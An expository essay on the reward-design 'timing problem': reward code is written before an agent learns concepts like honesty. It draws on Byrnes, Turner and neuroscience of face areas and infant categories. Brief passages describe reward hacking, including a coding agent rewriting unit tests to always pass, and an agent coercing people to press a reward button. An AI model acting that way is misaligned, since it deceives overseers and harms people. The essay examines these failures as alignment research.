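# Reward functions written before the learned concepts they should target exist

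## The order in which reward code and concepts come into being

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each moment a piece of code, the reward function, outputs a number for how good that moment is, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it does more of whatever earned high numbers. A programmer writes the reward function before training starts. The agent may begin with no knowledge and learn every concept from experience, starting with edges and sounds, then objects and people, and eventually perhaps friendship or honesty. Many of the things a designer would most like to reward involve concepts the agent learns late, so the code that should refer to those concepts is finished before they exist. Animals face a version of this timing problem too, because genes lay down the circuits for pleasure and pain before the animal has learned anything about its surroundings.

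### The parts of the agent and what each can read

The agents discussed here use a world model, a learned representation of how things are and what will happen next. Its contents are unlabeled, so a pattern of activity in it may represent rain without anything identifying it as rain. The model lets an agent plan by predicting where different courses of action lead. The agent compares the predicted results using its value function, a learned estimate of future reward.

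Textbooks often train the value function by temporal-difference learning. After each step the algorithm applies the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ the one it has reached, r the reward it received on the way, α a learning rate, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The estimate rises if things turned out better than it predicted and falls if they turned out worse. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example of a child and a hot stove in *Big picture of motivation*, part of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised 2026). The burn delivers a large negative r, and the estimate for "my hand is about to touch the stove" drops. The next time the child considers touching the stove, the value function rates the plan poorly and the child drops it without being burned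 again. Long-term plans therefore depend on the value function, as Byrnes stresses in *Reward Function Design* (2025). The reward function has its effect only after the agent has acted, which is too late for some plans.

The two functions also take different inputs. A reward function typically reads channels that its author has wired in, such as a pain sensor or the score in a game. The value function takes the world model's activity as its input, so it can respond to honesty once some pattern in that activity stands for honesty. But it learns which grades to give only from rewards. Byrnes points out in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that if a programmer sets the reward to zero at all times in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, the program will produce random outputs forever.

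Reward code usually depends only on things outside the agent's world model, but there are exceptions. A curiosity reward, for instance, can reward the agent for surprise, measured by the world model's prediction errors. The programmer can write this reward in advance because every world model makes prediction errors, whatever it models. A reward that targets the model's concept of honesty can't be written the same way, because the model has no such concept until it learns one.

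### Learning from scratch, and Byrnes's two subsystems

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes defines a system as learning from scratch if its outputs are useless to the organism at first and become useful only through learning within the organism's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive. The idea is narrower than the old "blank slate", since genes or programmers may fix the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and the learning rates in any amount of detail, but they do not supply the content.

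Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume works this way: the cortex and striatum (about 80%) and the cerebellum (roughly another 10%). He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. Genes specify the Steering Subsystem's circuits, which work from birth. These circuits supply the rewards and run many reflexes. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

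In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem's contents to what programmers call business logic, code that spells out specific requirements one after another. For example, one rule produces goosebumps when the animal is cold. Another responds to under-nourishment by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for finding food, and slowing growth. On this account, a squirrel and a human have broadly similar learning algorithms in the cortex but learn very different skills, largely because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social standing. Byrnes calls this example oversimplified.

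One argument for this assumption comes from the brain's wiring. The adult cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so genes can hardly specify every connection. Genetically identical fruit flies also differ in how comparable cells are wired. If the mixing is random at this fine scale, downstream cells have to learn to use the mixed signals. Evidence from newborns is harder to interpret. Some researchers hold that the cortex does not control an infant's movements at birth, but researchers have disputed for decades even whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts about the brain he has explained using this assumption, which is weak support for a reader who has not accepted those explanations.

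Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis, because they think the mind has specialised inborn modules. If they are right, the timing problem is smaller for brains, since an inborn reward circuit could connect to an inborn concept. The problem is no smaller for a machine whose programmers start it from random weights, because that machine learns from scratch even if the cortex does not.

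Byrnes is interested in brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn by methods like the brain's, above all reinforcement learning with a world model. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he places himself in a small group that expects AI research to return to agents of this type and includes Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver. Programmers who build such an agent will have to fill in the reward function in its source code.

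### Sugar, honesty and a missing variable

In an imaginary project, programmers write the reward function in January and freeze it. Training starts in February with a world model that consists of several billion random numbers and predicts nothing. By March the model has learned recurring patterns in its input, and then patterns among those patterns, a few of which track edges, voices, and the way doors behave. Around June, if at all, when the reward code has already been running for months, one of these patterns begins to respond to something like honesty, such as a person admitting a mistake when a lie would have been easier.

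Suppose the programmers had wanted to reward two things, sugar and honesty:

```
def reward(body, world_model):
    if body.sugar_on_tongue > 0.1:
        return 1
    if world_model.agent_is_honest:   # no such variable
        return 1
    return 0
```

The first test, which reads a sugar sensor, works from the first day because whoever installed the sensor knows which wire it uses, and that wire's meaning won't change as the agent learns. The second test depends on a concept in the world model, which is a large array of numbers, so the programmer would have to write something like `world_model[i]` or a formula over many entries. Byrnes points out that early in training the concept may not be there at all, in which case no value of i is correct. At best, he says, it is buried somewhere in a huge unlabelled data structure, so a correct value may exist but nobody knows it. He adds that the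 same problem arose in evolution. A drive to have many descendants would have been useful, but the genome could not attach reward to that concept, and some people never form it.

Designers can fall back on a proxy, a signal they can compute in advance that usually goes along with the target. For example, a person could press a button whenever the agent seems honest. The agent may then come to want the button pressed, and Byrnes warns in *The technical alignment problem* that a capable agent could resort to torturing people who refuse to press it.

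Byrnes accepts that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out what its programmers meant by honesty, but he argues that it could understand their intention without adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand them and still refuse to do it. In the imaginary project, likewise, the June agent's knowledge of what the programmers wanted is one more pattern in its world model, and no line of the January code links that pattern to reward. Rewarding the agent for "doing what we mean" doesn't help, because `agent_does_what_we_mean` is another variable that does not exist.

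### The symbol grounding problem in Byrnes's sense

The same gap between reward code and learned concepts appears in people. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, hurts his feelings with a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He attributes the hurt to an innate drive to feel liked and admired, which he thinks must be a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But everything that makes the remark insulting (who Rita is, what the political issue is, what her phrasing implied) consists of firing patterns that his cortex learned during his life, and those patterns somehow have to trigger the innate circuit.

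Genes cannot wire the relevant neurons to the circuit, because the genome contains nothing about Rita and does not specify which neurons will come to represent her. Learning alone does not explain the connection either, because it needs a signal that marks right and wrong answers. Here, that signal would have to indicate, at least some of the time, that an insult has just occurred, and its source would still need explaining.

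Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the phrase for the question of how symbols in a thinking system connect to the things in the world that they stand for. In Byrnes's version, that connection may already exist, since the cortex can represent Rita very well, but the learned symbol lacks a connection to the hardwired circuit that should react to it. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk gives a similar example, in which someone feels ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, even though the steering circuitry has no representation of "scientist".

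Byrnes concedes that a sceptic could argue that if no mechanism can connect reward code to learned concepts, this counts against learning from scratch. He doubts that conclusion. People plainly do have social feelings about learned concepts, so anyone who accepts his picture of the brain has to suppose that evolution produced such a mechanism. Most of the proposals for machines start from guesses about what it was.

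### Why two training runs put the same concept in different places

Two training runs usually store the same concept in different places. If a programmer trains one agent, finds its honesty pattern and writes that location into the next agent's reward code, the code will therefore usually point to the wrong place.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, demonstrate the reason with small networks. They trained pairs of networks to compress and rebuild data made of 64 features, each active about a tenth of the time, using only 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in a pair differed only in their random starting values. With more features than neurons, a neuron has to help represent several features. One network might put features 1 and 2 on one neuron and 3 and 4 on the next, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4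 with 5. Many groupings work about equally well, and the starting values determine which one training produces. On the features that both networks had learned, almost every neuron's correlation with its best match in the other network was below 0.5.

Larger networks behave similarly. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five independently trained copies of a small language model on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They called a neuron universal if its activity matched that of some neuron in another copy well above a random baseline. After 300,000 training steps, 5.71% of neurons qualified, up from 4.74% after 100,000. A looser threshold raised the figure to 11.33%. Switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off the others changed little. Universal neurons would still not help the programmer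 with the rehearsal plan, because the test searched the whole of the other network for a match, so matching neurons need not be in the same position.

The two runs may still learn the same things. When Longon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that separate mixed activity into individual features, agreement rose sharply in the 16- and 32-neuron pairs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reviews work in which networks with different random starts develop matching structure although their numerical coordinates differ. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports "an astonishing degree of universality in the macroscopic structure" of small language models across four random starts. The arrangement of concepts relative to one another seems to recur far more reliably than their addresses do. Some later proposals depend on this, but it doesn't help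 reward code that contains a fixed address.

### Two neighbouring problems

AI safety researchers often discuss two other ways reward can go wrong, which are easy to confuse with the timing problem.

In specification gaming, also called reward hacking or outer misalignment, the programmer can name the target but writes the wrong code for it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his daughter to gold. Byrnes's examples are a boat in a racing game that collected a high score in a way nobody intended, and a coding agent that earns its points by replacing the unit tests with a line that always returns "true". Better code is at least conceivable in these cases, because the game keeps track of the boats' positions and a programmer can lock the test files.

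Goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment, arises even with a good reward function. The value function only approximates future reward, and the approximation can fail in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. The brain's reward function would rate the drug as good, but the learned value function rates the plan of taking it as bad, and the value function determines what they do. We approve of that outcome because we are the agents, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent avoiding something it rewards.

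If the programmer had a working `agent_is_honest` variable from the first day, the timing problem would be gone, but the other two problems could remain. The programmer could still misuse the variable, for instance by rewarding each honest statement and getting an agent that never stops making them, and the value function could still generalise badly from the resulting rewards. In practice the problems contribute to one another. A designer who cannot refer to honesty has to reward a proxy, which the agent may then game. Byrnes accordingly classes the difficulty of turning intentions into code as part of outer alignment. A separate name for the timing problem is useful because the remedy is different, as more careful wording cannot fix a line of code that refers to something that does not exist yet.

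The order is reversed for a pretrained language model. It first learns many concepts, including honesty, by predicting human text, and its developers apply reward only afterwards. The hard part is attaching the reward to the right one of these existing concepts.

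## The argument that learned concepts have no address fixed in advance

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that, because the genome is fixed before a person learns concepts such as family or death, evolution probably never attached reward directly to them, and that people came to care about them by some less direct route. If he is right, the designers of an AI might be able to use a similar route.

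### Turner's premises

Turner begins with a designer who wants an AI to value trees and, like the January programmer with honesty, cannot refer to them in advance. He thinks genes have the same trouble with a brain:

1. Genes can wire a circuit to a source of information only if that source is in a predictable place.
2. Sensory cells are in predictable places. Genes could therefore build a detector for cute faces that takes its input from the retina, and connect the detector to reward.
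3. The neurons that come to represent a learned concept differ from person to person, so their place is not predictable.
4. Genes therefore cannot build a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about their family and stays silent the rest of the time.

By the same reasoning, no inborn circuit can detect that a person is thinking about death, considering an affair or dealing with someone of higher status. Turner accepts that genes influence such thoughts, since genes help shape the whole adult brain, much as a programmer shapes a trained network by choosing the learning algorithm and the data. But this influence does not let genes specify where any concept will be located. He infers that genes hardcode fairly simple machinery, from which human values develop through learning.

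AI designers have a stake in this because of a three-way choice that Turner sets out. At least one of these statements has to be true:

- The genome found a way to reach learned concepts, and designers could copy it.
- The genome found a way, but it relied on something designers can't reproduce.
- The genome cannot reach the great majority of learned concepts at all.

Turner believes the last of these statements. He thinks it would be enormous news, because it would mean that people acquire their values without any circuit that reads their learned concepts, and AI designers might be able to do without one too. A method for reading those concepts that designers could copy would be equally welcome. One respondent pointed out that the statements can be true together if the genome can access a few concepts but not the rest. Even if Turner is right, designers would still have to find out which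 simple rewards and what kind of upbringing produce the values they want.

### Blind people and the usual place for a concept

Brains might differ neuron by neuron and still arrange their concepts in roughly the same way. Edge detectors form at the back of the cortex in nearly everyone. Shape detectors might form at a typical distance from them, and the concept of a person at a typical distance from the shape detectors. A genetically specified circuit could then target the concept's usual location.

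Turner answers this with the case of people born blind. Their cortex receives no visual input, and he says it develops dramatically different functional areas. A circuit that read the person concept from its location in sighted people would read from the wrong place in blind people, who should then lack whatever concern for others the circuit produces. But blind people do care about others, so Turner concludes that the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important reason why people care about one another.

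Turner allowed that evolution might have found a cleverer way to detect thoughts about other people, but put the chance below 4%. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, he gave about 8% to a broader claim, that the genome can access several interesting kinds of mental event. He lowered this to 3% in August 2022, after reading about a 1950s dispute between animal behaviour researchers. Konrad Lorenz had called a chick's pecking innate. Daniel Lehrman replied that pecking develops out of movements the embryo makes inside the egg, and that the word "innate" stops people from looking for such histories. Lehrman's argument gives Turner only modest support, because pecking is a movement and the question is whether genes can access a concept. The percentages are Turner's own judgements and were not calculated.

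### Searching for a concept with stored examples

Genes might not need a learned concept's address if they can carry instructions for finding the concept. One critic of Turner imagined a genome that stores ten compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain has matured, some mechanism runs the pictures through it and connects the reward circuit to whichever neuron responds most strongly. The critic did not think brains literally do this, and expected evolution to have hardcoded only a few things in this way. The example shows how a few constraints can pick out a concept without defining it. For death, the constraints might be that it follows severe illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. The concept that best fits these constraints may include ghosts for some people and not others, but they will all predict that a dead lion can't bite.

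The proposal undermines the premise that a circuit can connect only to a predictable place, because a fixed procedure can find something whose location varies. It also works for blind people, at least for concepts they can recognise without sight, because the search does not depend on where the concept is.

Turner replied that schemes like this tend to look workable until somebody tries them, and that ingredients such as unconsciousness and loss of power are themselves learned concepts in unknown places. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on a theory of how values form, pointed out that adults often have to tell children that death is not a long sleep. He argued that an inborn aversion to death should appear as soon as a child has the concept. Pope also doubted that the aversion needed explaining, because death prevents a person from getting most of the other things they want, so anyone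 who can foresee it will want to avoid it. He wrote that he would also hate his arm to turn into a balloon animal, although evolution did not prepare him for that.

The objection about ingredients is serious for death but weaker for trees. Genes can locate visual cells, and a picture is a pattern of activity in those cells, so a search by stored examples could in principle work for things with a distinctive look, sound or smell. Another participant suggested that an infant's brain could store the face it sees most often and tie that face to reward. Turner agreed that genes could arrange this, but said it probably wouldn't locate the concept "family". Jacob Cannell's proxy matching is a more developed idea of this sort. A simple inborn circuit picks out a learned concept during an early phase, and the concept then takes over the circuit's role.

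AI designers could store far more examples than a genome can, but the critic who proposed the search doubted that it would keep working on a very capable AI, whose concepts might not match ours. For example, a system that can calculate how a coin will land from its spin and the air currents has little need for the concept of a random toss. The critic therefore chose the middle option in Turner's list, that evolution found a solution which does not carry over to advanced machines.

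### Goals set through the body

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Turner's account begins too late in evolution. Organisms were finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing long before any of them had a cortex, and some still do so without neurons. Evolution had therefore already built control circuits that specified many of the states an animal should seek. When it added a large learning system, it connected that system to the old circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, so it did not have to locate goals inside the new system's world model.

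On this account, the cortex learns, among other things, to predict bodily signals such as hunger or a racing heart. When a person sees a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon, the older circuits produce a fear response, and the cortex learns to expect it and plan around it. Kulveit concludes that learned concepts are bound to the old goals by default, because the cortex formed them partly to predict the signals those goals produce.

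Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked what evidence there was that they give genes access to abstract concepts. He also could not see how bodily signals would make love of family easier to specify. Kulveit's proposal is compatible with most of Turner's argument. Bodily signals arrive along fixed nerves, as the taste of sugar does, so they give hardwired circuits more inputs, but none of these inputs is a learned concept. The link between weapons and fear still has to be learned, and that learning requires occasions when the old circuits respond to something they can detect unaided, such as pain or a sudden loud noise. Kulveit adds a reason to expect these signals to be numerous and informative, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine the circuits that compute them.

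### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected later in 2022 that human values are plainly accessible to the genome because they are heritable. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that genetic differences account for. Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, that found an average heritability of 49%. He put the heritability of political values at about 40%. He also thought Turner and Pope's theory implied that genes matter most at the start of life, whereas heritability often grows with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

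These figures show that genes affect values, but not how. A gene that makes people tall will also tend to make them better at basketball, but that doesn't mean the genome contains a representation of basketball. Pope said he would have guessed that genes explain about half the variation in values, and that the theory was about how they do so.

Steven Byrnes offered a mechanism that fits the rise with age. Suppose Alice was born with a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but grew up without hearing any. She will not be an authoritarian child, but as an adult she will meet more people and read more, and is likely to come across the ideas that suit her. Relatives with similar reward functions will drift towards similar views in the same way, without any gene referring to authoritarianism. Byrnes admitted that he did not know what kind of reward function would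 have this effect, so his answer shows only that indirect influence is possible.

Miller also made an argument that does not depend on twins. He wrote that genes build hearts and spines without first scanning a finished heart, and that our failure to imagine how they might code for a fear of death is no evidence that they can't. But a reward circuit for thoughts of death, unlike a heart, has to connect to a concept its owner will learn, and Turner asks how that connection forms.

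More specific genetic evidence could settle the matter. One commenter suggested looking for a gene whose only observable effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene would be hard to explain through general differences in temperament, and it would suggest that the genome has fine control over that concept, whatever the mechanism. The heritability figures Miller collected don't isolate such specific effects.

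### Faces as a test of learning from scratch

Turner treats the idea that the cortex learns everything from scratch as the simplest reason to think that the genome cannot access concepts, though his argument does not strictly require it. Researchers have tested the idea most thoroughly with faces. Humans and monkeys have patches of cortex that respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects, and the patches lie in similar places in different individuals. If genes build a face concept there, they could also wire it to reward.

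*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques raised without seeing faces. The staff who raised them wore welders' masks, and curtains hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three monkeys could hear and smell them. They had toys and moving furry surrogates, and their keepers played with them several times a day. The team later scanned the three monkeys, along with four raised normally, while they looked at pictures.

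The normally raised monkeys consistently had four or five face patches. In the face-deprived monkeys, face responses were weak, varied from scan to scan, or did not appear. The team compared each monkey's pattern of face responses across sessions, leaving out tissue that preferred objects, and found an average correlation of 0.72 in the normal monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones. The deprived monkeys still had patches for bodies and scenes in the usual places. Their hand-selective areas averaged 311 voxels (here, one-millimetre cubes of tissue), against 202 in the normal monkeys.

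Arcaro and colleagues think genes supply a map of the visual field and experience determines what its parts specialise in. Infant monkeys look straight at whatever matters to them, so the part of the map that handles the centre of gaze regularly receives images of faces and specialises in them. That would explain, without an inborn face concept, why face patches appear in the same places. In line with this, when the team showed pictures containing both faces and hands, all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands.

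The deprived monkeys might have been born with a face area that they lost for lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such an area at birth, and that a predisposition which disappears without experience is hard to distinguish from learning. The distinction still matters for the timing problem, because a reward circuit could connect to a face area that existed for even a few weeks. The gaze results can't exclude an early preference either, since the deprived monkeys were more than 90 days old when the team first showed them pictures of faces. A later review involving the same experiment, *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, adds that the monkeys' face regions stayed weaker than normal even after they had started seeing faces, which may indicate a critical period early in life.

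Studies of blind people complicate this argument. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned people who had been blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed objects. According to the MIT News article *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*, there were 15 participants, and the objects were faces, hands, chairs and mazes on a rotating ring. Touching a face produced a selective response in the same area as in sighted people, and the response was about as strong as when sighted people touched the models.

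Blind people have no centre of gaze, so the account that Arcaro and colleagues give for monkeys can't be the whole explanation in humans. A built-in preference for curves doesn't explain the face area in blind people either, because the area responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes. Its connections to the rest of the brain were a better explanation. The team trained a computer model on how activity in the face area of sighted people correlates with activity elsewhere in the brain, and the model predicted where the face area would be in blind people. Training on blind people also predicted where it would be in sighted people. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior researcher, takes this as a sign that connections present at birth help to determine what the area becomes.

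This finding weakens Turner's argument from blindness, since at least one category appears in its usual place in people who have never seen. It does not show that the concept is inborn, because the participants had spent their lives among people and had presumably touched faces, including their own. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, taught blind people to recognise schematic faces that a device had converted into sound, and the left face area responded preferentially to those too. Our ancestors never encountered faces in that form, so learning must have contributed at least the link between the sounds and faces.

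The area also responds to different things in blind people. A 2023 conference talk, *Visual experience is necessary for dissociation of responses to faces versus language*, reported scans of 11 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people. In the blind participants, the face voxels again responded to touched faces, but they also responded to spoken words and Braille. In sighted people, they showed no such response to words. If genes connected this area to a reward circuit, the connection would signal faces in a sighted person and faces or words in a blind one. A single voxel also contains many thousands of neurons, so predicting which voxel responds to faces falls far short of predicting which neurons represent one person's face.

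### Evidence from infants

Scans of newborns support Kanwisher's suggestion about early connections. In *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex are organized by cytoarchitecture*, Kubota, Yan and colleagues (2025) traced nerve-fibre bundles in 42 infants up to about six months old and 21 adults. They examined regions of the visual cortex that specialise in faces, bodies, words or scenes in adults. A classifier trained on the other participants predicted a region's adult specialty from its connections alone with 83% accuracy, and its type of cortical tissue with 97% accuracy. The classifier was no less accurate for newborns than for adults.

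The infants' brains were therefore already wired in ways that suit each location to its later job. The locations may not have been doing those jobs yet, since the team identified them in adult brains and newborns can't read. This early wiring is compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis, in which genes determine the brain's large-scale wiring.

Results from slightly older babies are harder to reconcile with slow learning. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age*, scanned awake babies as they looked at pictures from 12 everyday categories. The team left out faces because humans probably have special mechanisms for them. They got usable data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. The younger babies' brain activity already separated animate from inanimate things, although infants don't show this distinction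 in their looking behaviour until about ten months. The separation was faint at first. After the team allowed for simple features such as colour and size, its correlation with a perfect animate–inanimate division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* concerns faces, and *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* finds responses to scenes in babies who can't yet move about on their own. But all these babies had spent weeks or months looking at the world. O'Doherty and colleagues found that an artificial neural network organised the same pictures in a similar way, which suggests that visual input alone can teach the relevant features. The scans show that babies either learn some categories quickly or start with part of them,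 but don't show which.

### What nativists say is inborn

Nativists hold that much of the mind's structure is unlearned. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, argues for a large set of inborn learning systems, each specialised for one subject. He relies partly on the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose review of "core knowledge" covers systems that infants and other animals share, including those for approximate number, physical objects, agents and the geometry of a space.

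Newborns may be able to tell five things from ten but not fifteen from twenty. If a toy duck goes behind a screen and a truck of about the same size comes out, young infants show no surprise, apparently because the system that tracks objects does so regardless of their kind. Infants treat something as an agent if it starts moving by itself, has eyes, or steers round obstacles to reach a goal, and they then expect it to take an efficient route. Children who have lost their bearings in a rectangular room look for a hidden toy in both the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same shape. They ignore a coloured wall that would show which corner is correct, and rats make much the same mistake.

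Carruthers infers that such knowledge is inborn because it appears early, appears everywhere and would have been useful to our ancestors. This is reasonable evidence for specialised starting points, but weaker evidence about where in the brain they are, and some could lie outside the parts that Byrnes thinks learn from scratch. The two positions are also closer than they may seem, because for Carruthers an inborn system usually learns about its subject in a special way, and the facts it learns still come from experience.

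He applies the same idea to values. Each emotional system starts with a few inborn values, such as a dislike of bitter tastes or a liking for light strokes at about three centimetres per second, and learns others. Children who have eaten broccoli dipped in sugar or peanut butter, for example, come to enjoy it plain. Bitterness and stroking reach the brain through dedicated sensory channels, so Turner's argument allows for these inborn values.

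### What an inborn concept would and would not solve

If infants have an inborn system that marks some things as agents, and its output is in a predictable place, the timing problem does not arise for the concept of an agent. It would remain for narrower concepts, because a signal that an agent is nearby doesn't distinguish a friend from a stranger. It would also remain for concepts such as money or "scientist", which are too recent for inborn detectors to have evolved.

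Honesty is a harder case because Carruthers also argues for an inborn faculty for understanding other people's minds. If he is right, thoughts about what others believe may occur in a predictable region. But the particular thought that Rita is hiding a mistake depends on what one has learned about Rita and about mistakes. An inborn faculty would therefore let a reward circuit be connected in advance to roughly the right region, but wouldn't specify which pattern of activity there the circuit should respond to.

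Programmers can build concepts into a machine before it learns anything. One participant in the debate over Turner's argument proposed a coarse, built-in world model with a few concepts, such as "other humans", which learning may refine. The reward function could refer to those concepts from the start, but not to any that learning adds. However, programmers would have to write each built-in concept by hand, and nobody has written a definition of honesty that works. They could write something cruder, such as a detector for face-like shapes or raised voices.

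## Hardwired detectors and the predictors they train

A reward function can use any quantity that a fixed procedure can calculate from sensory input. Besides sugar and pain, this includes anything that circuits working from birth can detect in sights, sounds and smells. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the examples of seeing a slithering snake or a skittering spider, smelling rotten food and, in camouflaged animals, recognising surroundings they will blend into. These innate detectors are crude, but a reward circuit can connect to them before the animal has learned anything, and their output can later train other circuits that respond to learned concepts.

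### What a fixed circuit can detect

The circuit that makes a mouse run from a bird responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper visual field. Genes can't connect this circuit to the neurons in the visual cortex that learn to represent such blobs, so Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that innate reactions need their own sensory processing. For vision, he points to the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that receives signals from the eyes. Taste signals also go to both the brainstem and the cortex. The neuroscientist David Linden treats this duplication as a sign of evolution's lack of foresight. Byrnes disagrees and says he would build both systems into an AGI. The fixed system provides stable triggers, while the learning system can pick up patterns too specific to have evolved detectors, such as the smell of one particular tree.

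Byrnes expects the visual detectors to respond to fairly simple patterns of blobs and moving textures, and to be far less capable than a modern image classifier. A spider detector may have evolved because venomous spiders killed people, but it will also give false positives for centipedes and harmless spiders. It may also give a false negative for an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still. Since the circuit is innate, it does not improve as a person learns more about spiders.

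Simple circuits may still control fairly complex behaviour. After less than two weeks of gestation, a newborn opossum climbs into its mother's pouch and finds a teat. A commenter on *The Short-Term Predictor*, another part of Byrnes's series, doubted that the brainstem and hypothalamus could guide this behaviour. Byrnes cited a 1982 report that infant rats "appear to suckle normally" after surgeons remove their cortex. He calls this result suggestive but not definitive, because the surgery leaves other learning parts of the brain in place. A newborn might only need to move towards a stronger smell and turn at random when it hits an obstacle.

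### Newborns and face-like patterns

The monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised without faces lacked normal face patches in the cortex, but they could have had a cruder innate face detector elsewhere in the brain. Researchers have looked for one in human newborns. In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested 40 babies at a median age of nine minutes, before the babies had seen a real face. The babies turned their eyes and heads to follow a moving schematic face significantly more than they did for two scrambled versions of it or a blank.

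Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, replicated the result with babies in their first hour of life and found that the preference declined during the second month. Easterbrook, Kisilevsky and colleagues (1999), in *Newborns discriminate schematic faces from scrambled faces*, tested 35 babies aged one to three days. They followed patterns with facial features further than a blank, but later researchers count the study as a failure to replicate the preference for properly arranged faces. Turati and colleagues (2002) say in *Newborns' preference for faces* that most other studies agree with the original finding.

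Their own experiments suggest that newborns respond to an asymmetry between the top and bottom of a pattern, which a face has because its two eyes are above one mouth. Three dots in that arrangement are enough to attract a newborn, and the International Congress of Infant Studies' *At First Sight* adds that other primates, chicks and turtles show a similar preference. A detector of this kind would fire at many things that aren't faces and would probably miss an upside-down face.

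Babies also learn quickly, which makes tests on older newborns hard to interpret. *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?* (2026) reports that babies two to five days old preferred adult faces to newborn faces. The preference was strong for upright faces of the babies' own race but disappeared for faces of another race and for upside-down faces. This pattern fits familiarity better than an inborn template. But a few days of experience can't explain the results from babies who were nine minutes old.

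Byrnes thinks the brainstem forces newborns to attend to faces and speech, and that an AGI may need something similar early in training. Even a poor face detector could help by making a baby look at people while its cortex learns what people are.

### When the best reward differs from the real goal

It might seem that a designer who could reward the real goal directly would have no use for crude signals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that this is often wrong. They separated the reward an agent receives from its fitness, the score by which evolution or a designer judges the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the definition as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

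r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩

Here A is an agent with a particular learning algorithm, and R is the set of reward functions it could have. P is the range of environments it might be born into, and e is one environment drawn from it. The history h is everything that happens when the agent lives in e and learns from reward function r. F gives that history a fitness score, and E is the average over environments and histories. R includes a function that rewards the agent for gaining fitness, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than that one.

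In the hungry-thirsty experiment, Singh and colleagues put a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid with internal walls. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one lifetime to the next. Eating ended the animal's hunger for a single step and earned it one point of fitness. Drinking earned nothing, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The animal learned by a form of temporal-difference learning over 75,000 steps. The team tried 3,240 reward functions, all of which depended only on whether the animal was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one gave these rewards:

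| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

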